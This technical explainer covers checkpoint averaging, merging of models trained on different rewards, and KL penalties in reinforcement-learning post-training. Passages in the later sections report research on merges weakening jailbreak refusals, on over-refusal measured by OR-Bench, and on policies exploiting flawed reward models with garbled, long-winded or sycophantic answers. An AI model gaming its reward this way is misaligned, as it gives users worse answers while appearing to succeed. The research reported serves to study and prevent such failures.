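This argument holds only if the loss function stays the same while the run produces the checkpoints. If developers change the data partway through, the older and newer checkpoints move toward different minima, and their average is a compromise between the two. The same could happen in reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the effective weights of the rewards drift as the model improves. Most published tests of checkpoint averaging concern pretraining, where the loss function stays fixed for long stretches.

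### Averaging instead of lowering the learning rate

The usual way to reduce noise is to lower the learning rate near the end of training, called decay or annealing. Many developers use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls. They must choose when the decay starts and how long it lasts, and to extend training later they must go back to a checkpoint from before the decay. A warmup-stable-merge schedule keeps the rate constant after warmup and averages checkpoints instead of lowering the rate.

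Averaging can stand in for decay because it shrinks the later updates. Let θ₀ be the first checkpoint in the window and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ the changes between successive checkpoints. The second checkpoint is θ₀ + *u*₁, the third is θ₀ + *u*₁ + *u*₂, and so on. The uniform average of all four is

$$\bar\theta = \theta_0 + \tfrac34 u_1 + \tfrac12 u_2 + \tfrac14 u_3$$

Three of the four checkpoints contain *u*₁ but only one contains *u*₃, so the updates count for less and less, as if the learning rate had fallen in a straight line. In general, an update's strength equals the total weight of the checkpoints saved after it:

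$$w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + \dots + c_k$$

Tian and colleagues also invert this formula to imitate any falling schedule *w*. A developer sets *c*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ₊₁, gives the newest checkpoint a weight of *w*ₖ, and gives θ₀ the remaining weight.

They compared the two approaches on their 16-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. Each branch then trained on another 400 billion tokens of high-quality data. The branch with learning-rate decay reached an average benchmark score of 62.67. The other branch kept its rate constant, and a uniform average of its checkpoints scored 63.95. Weighting the checkpoints to imitate a square-root-shaped decay gave 64.06, and an exponential moving average gave 63.01. After supervised fine-tuning, the uniform average still scored higher than the decayed model, 64.07 to 62.90.

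The merged model nevertheless had a higher language-modeling loss than the model trained with decay, 0.697 compared with 0.675. Its better benchmark scores therefore cannot come from a lower training loss. Tian and colleagues suggest that it generalizes better, but this is one comparison on one model.

Li and colleagues at ByteDance trained many more models. The conventional ones had 411 million to 70 billion parameters, and the mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, had up to 200 billion. Merging checkpoints from the constant-rate phase raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a 13-billion-parameter model and from 54.3 to 61.6 for a 100-billion-parameter one.

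They also split the 13-billion-parameter run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each branch for 250 billion more, one at a constant learning rate and the other with learning rate decay. Early on, averages from the constant-rate branch clearly outperformed the decayed model, and later the two were about equal. Developers can therefore use an average to estimate how well a model would perform after decay, without running the decay.

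The best spacing between checkpoints grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model to 80 billion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter one. By the end of training, averaging 15 checkpoints scored almost one point higher than averaging 3. The choice among uniform, linear and exponential weights hardly mattered. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, however, the exponential average was clearly worse.

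When Li and colleagues began the next training stage from a merged checkpoint, the loss was slightly lower at first, but the final results were about the same as without merging. Merging was more useful for repairing a failed run. They made a small model's training collapse by setting a very high learning rate, then averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and restarted from the result. The new run passed the point where the original had collapsed and continued normally.

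### Merged checkpoints in released models

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose developers used averaging mainly to monitor pretraining. They saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and regularly made separate averages of the checkpoints from the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. The best of the three scored an average of 2 to 4 points higher than the newest checkpoint across 12 benchmarks. Picking the highest of three scores slightly inflates the result, but probably cannot explain a gap that large. NVIDIA estimates that trial decay runs giving the same information could have required about 16% of the pretraining computation.

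The learning rate then fell over the last 5 trillion of the 25 trillion training tokens, and the advantage of averaging checkpoints mostly disappeared. In experiments on a smaller model, averaging outperformed learning-rate decay over windows of about 500 billion tokens but not over 1 or 1.5 trillion. NVIDIA still chose an average of checkpoints from a 500-billion-token window as the base model for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

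The Korean company SK Telecom used a much narrower window for its 688-billion-parameter model. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the released base model as an average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, taken about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the newer ones. By then the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak, but it stayed constant during the final stage, so there was still some noise for averaging to remove. SK Telecom states that merging consistently gave a stronger model than any individual checkpoint, but publishes no scores from before and after merging.

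### When averaging fails

Averaging checkpoints helps little once the learning rate has decayed, because the checkpoints are already close together near the minimum. Tian and colleagues merged checkpoints from a decay phase and, separately, applied decay to a merged model. Neither combination performed better than merging or decay alone.

The most detailed example is a German-English model. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak and trained for another 1.58 trillion tokens at that rate. They then tried 22 merges, using uniform averages, exponential averages and blends of two checkpoints. The table compares two of the best merges with the single checkpoint they had chosen. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

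| | English accuracy (%) | German accuracy (%) | English bits per byte | German bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen checkpoint | 77.39 | 80.10 | 0.4390 | 0.3656 |
| Uniform average of 13 checkpoints, from the chosen one onward | 77.28 | 80.34 | 0.4396 | 0.3637 |
| Exponential average of 16 checkpoints, ending with the chosen one | 77.37 | 80.27 | 0.4397 | 0.3641 |

Both merges are slightly better in German and slightly worse in English. These differences are tiny, and a single checkpoint can favor one language by chance, like the checkpoint at 0.3 in the two-loss example, so they are weak evidence that averaging produces a compromise between languages. Droste and colleagues saw no clear winner and kept the single checkpoint.

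Averaging can do harm when the checkpoints are too far apart. If the center of the scatter moves a distance *v* between checkpoints and has just reached the minimum, the uniform average of *k* independent checkpoints lags behind by *v*(*k* − 1)/2. Its expected excess loss is

$$\frac{h}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{v^2(k-1)^2}{4}\right]$$

With ten checkpoints and *v* = 0.1σ, the bracket is about 0.3σ², well below the σ² of a single checkpoint. With *v* = 0.3σ it is about 1.9σ², so the developer would do better to use the newest checkpoint alone. Li and colleagues saw this early in training. After 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart, which spanned most of the run so far, scored lower than the unmerged model. Linear weights did best at that stage because they are larger for newer checkpoints.

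Checkpoints that are far apart may lie around different minima. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)² is zero at its two minima, θ = −1 and θ = 1. If one checkpoint sits at each minimum, their average is θ = 0, where the loss is 1. The loss curve bends upward at both checkpoints but downward at their average.

Changes in curvature also limit how well averaging can imitate decay. The weighted sum of updates uses the updates that the run actually made. If the learning rate had really fallen, the model would have visited different points and received different updates there. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, show that this can be corrected exactly when the loss is a fixed parabola. A full step multiplies the distance from the minimum by *t* = 1 − η*h*, and a step at strength *W* multiplies it by 1 − *W* + *Wt*. Two steps at strengths 2/3 and 1/3 therefore multiply it by

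$$\left(\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 t\right)\left(\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 t\right) = \tfrac29 + \tfrac59 t + \tfrac29 t^2$$

The three saved checkpoints lie at distances proportional to 1, *t* and *t*², so weights of 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9 reproduce the decayed run exactly. A uniform average, which gives each checkpoint a weight of 1/3, produces a different result. The corrected weights do not depend on *h*, so they work in both steep and flat directions.

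No such correction is exact when the curvature changes along the path. Wang and colleagues constructed two losses that produce identical checkpoints at a constant learning rate but different endpoints under decay, so no method can compute the right endpoint from the checkpoints alone.

They tested their weights on checkpoints from two public models with 3 and 9 billion parameters. For windows of about 0.4 trillion tokens, the corrected weights were no better overall than Tian and colleagues'. For windows of about 1.5 trillion tokens, the corrected weights led to mathematics scores that were 9 to 11 points higher for the smaller model and 33 to 36 points higher for the larger one. The larger model's difference was partly due to it no longer generating usable answers when merged with the standard weights. Even with the corrected weights, the best single checkpoint in the window outscored the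 average in 118 of 270 comparisons on individual tasks.

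## Merging models trained on different rewards

A developer can train a separate model on each reward and then combine the finished weights, instead of summing the rewards in one training run. The balance between the rewards then depends on the proportions of the merge, so the developer can try dozens of balances without training again. But no training step tests the merged model, which works only if weights between those of the separate models also make a good model. The proportions also do not correspond directly to how much each reward counts.

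### Task vectors and linear merges

Suppose several specialists start from the same weights θ₀, and training on task *i* ends at θᵢ. The task vector records how much training changed each weight:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a multiple of these changes to the starting weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

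A linear merge is a weighted average of the models' parameters, Σ λᵢθᵢ, with coefficients λᵢ that sum to 1. Since θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ, this average equals θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ. A linear merge differs from task arithmetic mainly in how far it moves from θ₀. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the starting model and 0.56 and 0.48 in two specialists, the task vectors contain +0.06 and −0.02. An equal linear merge gives 0.52, while task arithmetic with λ = 1 applies both changes in full and gives 0.54.

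Developers can also subtract a task vector, which Song and Zheng describe as a way to remove behavior such as toxic language. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, computes the copy's task vector and subtracts it from the original model.

### Why the models need a shared start

Two networks can give identical answers with very different weights. Take a tiny network with two neurons that computes

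$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

which equals *x* for every input. The first neuron has an input weight and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 for both. Swapping the two neurons produces another network that gives the same answers. In the average of the two networks every weight is 0, so the output is always 0.

Models fine-tuned from the same starting model mostly avoid this problem, because their neurons keep roughly the same roles. As a result, models anywhere along the straight line between their weights often perform well. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity, where a mode is a solution found by training. Networks trained separately from scratch usually lack this property. Merging them requires matching up their neurons first, which has so far worked only moderately well.

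### Rewarded soups

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) tested whether linear mode connectivity also holds when reinforcement learning pushes each model toward a different reward. The name comes from "model soups", averages of models trained on the same objective with different settings. The method trains one model per reward, all from the same starting model. It then merges them linearly with many different coefficients and keeps the merge that scores best on a user's preferred combination of rewards.

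The method rests on two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity for every reward *R*ₖ:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

If one specialist scores 10 on completeness and another scores 4, a merge halfway between them has to score at least 7.

The second hypothesis is that the merges cover the whole Pareto front, so that every optimal trade-off can be reached by some choice of coefficients. Nobody knows the true front for a large model, so Rame and colleagues compared the merges with models trained on a weighted sum of the rewards, (1−μ)*R*₁ + μ*R*₂. This method needs a new training run for every value of μ.

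For their main language experiments, they used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained small add-on modules using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that predates GRPO, with a KL penalty. In two of the tasks, the model had to summarize a Reuters news story or a Reddit post in one sentence. One reward model scored how complete the summary was, and the other how faithful it was to the source.

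The merges scored above the straight line between the specialists, as the first hypothesis requires. To test the second, Rame and colleagues measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower values are better. On Reuters stories, merging scored 0.367 and training on weighted rewards scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. Merging was about 8% worse on Reuters and 1% better on Reddit, with only two training runs in each case.

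The merged models also wrote coherent text. For a story about mobs in Malawi, the completeness specialist wrote that the victims were suspected of being vampires. A model merged one fifth of the way toward the faithfulness specialist did not mention vampires and reported nine deaths since mid-September.

The evidence for the second hypothesis is more limited on the other language tasks, which included answering technical questions and writing film reviews, because Rame and colleagues compared the merges with only a single model, trained on the equally weighted rewards. The summaries were also at most 32 tokens long, and the KL penalty kept the specialists close to their shared starting point, which makes merging easier. The method still worked when training was twice as long.

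Merging worked best when the rewards were similar. In image generation, moving the weights 10% or 20% of the way from one aesthetic specialist toward another improved both reward scores. In image captioning, where one metric conflicted with the others, training on weighted rewards beat merging. Rame and colleagues expect merging to do worse when rewards are fully opposed, the case where developers most need a good compromise.

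Developers can also average the weights of several reward models, as in WARM, a method from 2024. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists WARM among the ways to make rewards more robust. Averaging weakens mistakes that only one of the reward models makes, so a policy has less to exploit.

### Merging coefficients are not reward weights

Merging two specialists half and half may seem to give their rewards equal importance. A simple case shows why it doesn't. Suppose each reward falls off with the squared distance from its specialist's weights:

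$$R_i(\theta) = -\eta_i\,\|\theta - \theta_i\|^2$$

Here η*ᵢ* measures how steeply the reward falls. If a developer gives the rewards weights μᵢ, the best model is the one where the gradient of Σ μᵢRᵢ is zero:

$$\sum_i \mu_i \eta_i (\theta - \theta_i) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i \eta_i\, \theta_i}{\sum_i \mu_i \eta_i}$$

This is a linear merge with λᵢ proportional to μᵢηᵢ, so the best coefficient for a specialist depends on both how steep its reward is and how much the developer values that reward.

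With η₁ = 1 and η₂ = 4, an equal merge is optimal when μ₁ = 4μ₂, which means giving the first reward a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2. A developer who values the rewards equally should merge with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8. If the specialists are at 0 and 1, that merge is at θ = 0.8 and has rewards of −0.64 and −0.16, with a mean of −0.40. The equal merge, at θ = 0.5, has rewards of −0.25 and −1, with a mean of −0.625.

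GRPO has a similar problem, since a reward's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its assigned weight. With merging, a developer can at least correct the balance by testing other coefficients, which takes little compute. In the captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that setting the coefficients equal to the reward weights was already close to optimal.

Both rewards in this example have a single steepness, which is the same for every weight in the network. When the steepness differs from weight to weight, the best compromise may not lie on the line between the specialists at all. Suppose the specialists are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their rewards are

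$$R_1 = -a^2 - 4b^2, \qquad R_2 = -4(a-1)^2 - (b-1)^2$$

The second reward is more sensitive to *a* and the first to *b*, so a good compromise sets *a* close to the second specialist's value and *b* close to the first's.

| Weights (*a*, *b*) | *R*₁ | *R*₂ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist (0, 0) | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Equal merge (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Best for equal reward weights (0.8, 0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

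The merge scores much higher on average than either specialist, but training on both rewards together could find a model that beats the merge on both. Rame and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much reward merging loses compared with such a model. The limit grows with the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any direction. Here the ratio is 4 and the limit is 0.45, which equals the gap between the last two rows. If the ratio were 1, merging would lose nothing.

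### Interference, TIES and DARE

Task vectors can interfere with one another when a developer adds them together. Two specialist models may change the same weight in opposite directions, so the changes cancel. Fine-tuning also makes many small changes that contribute little to the task but add noise to the merge.

TIES, a method from 2023, deals with both problems in three steps. It first sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the entries with that sign:

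$$\theta^{(j)}_{\text{merged}} = \theta^{(j)}_0 + \frac{\lambda}{|A_j|}\sum_{i \in A_j} \hat\tau_i^{(j)}$$

Here τ̂ᵢ is the trimmed task vector and *A*ⱼ is the set of specialists whose entry for weight *j* has the winning sign. If three specialists change a weight by +0.5, −0.2 and +0.01, a plain average changes it by about +0.10. TIES drops the smallest entry. The total is positive, so TIES also leaves out the −0.2 and changes the weight by +0.5 when λ = 1.

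When specialists change a weight in opposite directions, TIES therefore keeps the larger change and discards the smaller one. This makes sense if the smaller change is noise, but not if the two rewards require different values for that weight.

DARE, from the same year, randomly removes each entry of a task vector with probability *p* and divides the rest by 1 − *p*, so that every entry keeps its original value on average. With *p* = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries remain and each becomes ten times larger. Two specialists then both change a given weight only 1% of the time, so their changes rarely conflict. However, the random removal adds noise to each entry, with a variance nine times the square of the entry's original value. Developers often apply DARE before TIES.

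### How merging performs in larger tests

The choice of merging method seems to matter less for larger models. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, merged up to eight specialists based on Google's PaLM-2, with 1 to 64 billion parameters. Larger models were easier to merge, and at the largest sizes averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with TIES performed similarly. Specialists trained from an instruction-tuned model merged better than those trained from a model that had only been pretrained. Merges of eight large specialists often did better on new kinds of task than one model trained on all eight tasks.

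Each of those specialists had a clearly separate task. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead merged publicly available models whose training goals could overlap or conflict. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 12 fine-tuned versions of each, and tested the merges on 16 benchmarks. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points.

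| Models merged | 1 (no merge) | 2 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −1.11 | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| TIES | −1.11 | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Iso-C | −1.11 | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

Only a quarter of the fine-tuned models beat their own base model, but merging all 12 fine-tuned versions of a base model by task arithmetic beat that base model every time. For three of the four base models, the merge also beat the best single fine-tuned version. The gain was small, and more elaborate methods did not increase it. Iso-C, which evens out the strength of the main directions in the combined task vector, moved the weights much further from the base model and lost accuracy. This fits the idea that good merges are found only in a limited region around the shared starting weights. TIES barely moved the weights, partly because Hitit and colleagues chose a scaling factor of λ = 0.1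 for it after tuning, compared with 1 for task arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues tested how merging handles conflicting behavioral targets, which general benchmarks do not show. They preference-tuned separate models for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations of these, then merged them. For comparison, they trained single models on mixtures of the same data. The table gives the average relative improvement over the original model on the three targets.

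| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Rewarded soup | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| TIES | +0.49% | +0.99% |
| DARE | +6.16% | +0.56% |
| RESM (their own method) | +14.97% | +3.36% |

RESM splits each task vector into its main directions and filters out what looks like noise before combining them. It beat the best data mixture on both models, but simple interpolation did not beat that mixture on either. The other methods ranked differently on the two models, so a developer could not have used the Llama results to pick a method for Mistral.

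### Training specialists so that they merge well

If specialists merge badly because their weights have moved too far apart, developers can change the training instead of the merging method. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) began *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* by showing how merges of narrow specialists fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately on mathematics and on code. As they increased the code specialist's share of the merge, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from about 85% to below 50%. Much of this fall reflects the code specialist's weakness at mathematics rather than interference, since it scored only about 54% on its own.

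A clearer failure came from merging two models, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. For nearly all prompts, the merged model used the style of whichever model had the larger coefficient, even when the prompt asked for the other style.

Training each specialist on some of the other's data fixed this problem. With a 70/30 split, the merged models did well at both mathematics and code over a wide range of coefficients, and the two answering styles stayed separate. The parabola example suggests why. If two losses have equal curvature and minima at 0 and 1, pure specialists end up at those minima, but specialists trained on 70/30 mixtures end up at 0.3 and 0.7, so they are closer together before merging. But averaging can then no longer reach balances outside that narrower range.

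Kim and colleagues turned this into a repeated procedure. They train specialists, test many merges, use the best one as the next starting point and adjust each specialist's data before training again. On both models tested, this gave a higher average score over mathematics, code and instruction following than merging specialists trained only once. But on MATH-500, the Qwen model scored 82.4%, slightly less than the 83.1% of an ordinary linear merge with well-chosen coefficients. All of these specialists were trained with supervised fine-tuning, so it remains open whether mixing rewards would help in the same way after reinforcement learning.

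### Whether safety behavior survives merging

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, merging did little harm to safety. Llama-3-8B scored 91.2 on Salad-Bench, a test of responses to harmful requests, and the models produced by the 13 merging methods scored from 88.0 to 92.2. Mistral-7B scored 78.1, and its merges scored from 80.1 to 84.4. However, all the Mistral merges scored lower than the original on honesty, by 0.4 to 6.1 points.

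The combined harmlessness score can rise even when a model becomes less safe, because it averages the safety benchmark Salad-Bench with OR-Bench, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. RESM raised Llama's combined score by 35%, but all of the gain came from OR-Bench, where the score rose from 27.0 to 69.3. The Salad-Bench score fell slightly to 89.9.

Merging can also preserve one safety behavior and destroy another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to rate how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale. They trained another copy to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then merged the two with equal coefficients.

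| | Harm level correct (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Rating specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, gave almost the same results as the linear merge. Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so the merged models probably did not give a valid rating for most prompts. A developer who tested only refusals would have concluded that the merge had preserved safety.

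Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the size of the task vectors. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, so they hardly opposed each other, but the refusal vector was four to five times longer in every layer. This explanation is convincing for TIES, because the method trims small entries and resolves sign conflicts in favor of larger ones. TIES chose the refusal specialist's sign in 73.5% of the conflicts.

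The size of the refusal specialist's changes explains the linear merge's poor rating accuracy less well. That merge applies half of the rating specialist's changes however large the refusal specialist's are, and half may not be enough to keep the rating skill. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, its large changes became much rarer, yet the linear merge still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly. Merging the rating specialist with the original model would show how much of the loss comes from halving alone, but they report no such test.

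A merge can also weaken or restore safety, depending on which model the developer adds. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its base version. As the base model's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to roughly the base models' level of 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the public base model. These results are consistent with that claim but don't guarantee it, because a merged network can behave differently from both of the models it combines.

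Fine-tuning a safe model for a new task can make it less safe. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces this damage and improves performance on the new task. But merging can also introduce unsafe behavior. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods pass on a specialist model's unsafe behavior along with its expertise. They got better results by including safety examples in the data used to choose how to merge.

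### Merging in commercial development

Commercial developers have merged separately trained models since at least 2024. Yadav and colleagues name Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 as examples. According to *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (Khalifa, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the Llama 3 report mentions averaging models trained with different data mixtures and settings but gives no further details. Hitit and colleagues cite Cohere's 2025 report on its model Command A as evidence that a merged model can keep much of the specialist models' performance in their own domains, though without surpassing them.

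Khalifa and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, show in more detail how a developer might choose the coefficients. They took 16 models from separate training runs in the development of a 104-billion-parameter model. Half came from supervised fine-tuning and half from preference tuning. The fine-tuned models were better at code, while the preference-tuned ones were better at following instructions and conversation.

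An automatic search for the best linear merge then started from equal coefficients. In each of 50 rounds, it proposed a new set, built the merged model and measured its average score on the chosen benchmarks. For code and instruction following, the result beat simpler merges by up to 2.2 points. The best merges gave nonzero coefficients to almost all 16 models, including some that scored poorly on the chosen benchmarks, so a model's own scores poorly predicted what it would add to a merge.

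This search maximized an equally weighted average of the benchmark scores, which was not the training objective of any of the 16 models. That average is also a scalarization, and the developers chose it after the training runs had finished. The merge with the highest average is on the Pareto front of the candidates tested, because any candidate that beat it on one benchmark without losing on another would have a higher average. But the search had only 50 rounds to set 16 coefficients, so it may have missed better merges.

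## Keeping the model close to its starting point

Merging a fine-tuned model with its earlier version can restore lost qualities besides safety, because it undoes part of the training. The older remedy, the KL penalty, is applied during training rather than afterward. It lowers the model's score as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the initial one. With both methods, the model earns somewhat less reward but stays closer to its starting point, and under ideal conditions the two are mathematically equivalent.

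### What the restraints protect

Training can weaken abilities that a model already has. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax when it comes from training on human preferences. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters before and after further training on legal or medical material. Under matched conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.66% after supervised fine-tuning but only 2.71% after direct preference optimization (DPO). Running DPO after fine-tuning restored some of the lost abilities. The tax on preference training was therefore small on average in these tests, but multilingual scores fell by about 9% in some models, and the Llama models refused unsafe requests less often.

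Standard benchmarks can miss such losses. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on tests of general knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual scores fell by 16.4%.

A second danger is that the model exploits a flawed reward. A learned reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and a model that moves far from its starting point can find responses that the reward model overrates. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) list garbled, long-winded and sycophantic answers as typical results. When they trained Google's Gemma 7B without a penalty, the reward rose rapidly, but the KL divergence from the initial model reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. They stopped the run and attributed the gain in reward largely to exploitation.

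Training can also reduce the variety of a model's responses. It shifts probability toward the responses that score best, so the model may stop producing other good ones. A common measure of this is pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that GRPO preserved pass@*k* at large *k* better when the developers kept replaying the model's earlier successful responses during training. Replay is another way to protect variety and does not require a reference model.

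### The best policy under a KL penalty

For each prompt, training with a penalty of strength β maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The algorithm can subtract β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) from the reward of each sampled response. The average of these deductions is β times the KL divergence.

The best policy has a simple formula:

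$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z* only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

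The term β log *Z* is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π\*.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them equally often. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the better answer's probability by *e*², or about 7.4, and leaves the other unchanged. Rescaling the two so they sum to 1 gives the better answer a probability of 7.4/8.4, or about 88%.

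More training would not raise this figure, because 88% is the optimal compromise between the reward and staying close to the reference model under this objective. A policy that always gave the better answer would have an average reward of 1 and a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, so it would score 1 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.65, compared with 0.72 for the 88% policy.

The formula also shows how the penalty protects variety and limits exploitation. For any two responses *a* and *b*,

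$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The penalty keeps the relative probability of two responses with equal rewards the same as in the reference model. Without it, any split between them would be optimal, including one that drops a good response.

Protection against a flawed reward depends on β. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical response with probability 0.001, but the reward model scores it 2 points higher than every other response. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the nonsensical response about 5% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives that response almost every time.

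The same restraint holds back good responses that the reference model rarely gives. If the better of the two answers starts at a probability of 1% instead of 50%, the optimum for β = 0.5 raises it to only 6.9%. This is a serious drawback when training is meant to teach a model something it can rarely do.

Best-of-*N* sampling produces a similar compromise without any training. The developer draws *N* responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) prove in *BOND* that the chosen responses follow the optimal policy for a penalty of β = 1/(*N* − 1) when the reward is essentially the logarithm of the share of the reference model's responses that a response beats or equals. Drawing two responses corresponds to β = 1, and drawing eleven to β = 0.1. Because only the ranking counts, a response that the reward model hugely overrates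 gains no more than one it overrates just enough to rank first.

### Recipes with and without the penalty

Reasoning recipes from 2025 differ on whether to use the penalty. DeepSeek kept it in R1, the reasoning model it released in January. ByteDance dropped it from its DAPO recipe in March, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its initial state anyway. Mistral's Magistral and Olmo 3 also omitted it. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, used a penalty whose strength could vary by domain and could be weak or absent in mathematics. The penalty is less necessary when programs check the answers, because these programs are harder to exploit than learned reward models.

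A training recipe can drop the penalty from reinforcement learning and still use a reference model elsewhere. DPO uses the formula for the best policy to treat log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) as a response's implied reward, and raises that reward for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The term with *Z* cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Olmo 3 therefore used a reference model in its preference tuning but not in its reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for legal work and research, also describes two rounds of DPO with a reference model before reinforcement learning.

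GRPO can change the strength of the penalty from prompt to prompt. The original version divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation σ but does not divide the penalty. Maximizing *r*/σ − β KL leads to the same policy as maximizing *r* − βσ KL, so the penalty's effective weight is βσ. For a reward of 0 or 1, σ is 0.5 on a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.1 on one it gets right 1% of the time, so the penalty is about five times weaker on the harder question.

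Most recipes measure the divergence only on the training prompts, so the penalty may not protect abilities that those prompts never exercise. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that handle images and text. They trained each model on a single task and tested it on ten other benchmarks. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions.

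| | Medical questions | Counting objects | Reading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | 82.5 | 68.6 |
| GRPO without penalty | 99.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 99.2 | 74.8 | 43.9 |
| CFA | 98.5 | 87.2 | 70.9 |

The penalty barely reduced performance on the trained task and preserved most of the model's counting ability, but document reading performance still fell by more than a third. Kumar and colleagues propose CFA, which instead penalizes changes in the model's predictions on 1,280 sequences of random tokens. These sequences are unrelated to any ability, but the model's predictions on them reveal drift that doesn't show up on the training prompts. Across three tasks and three model sizes, CFA's largest loss on any benchmark was 9.1%, compared with 36.0% for GRPO with a KL penalty.

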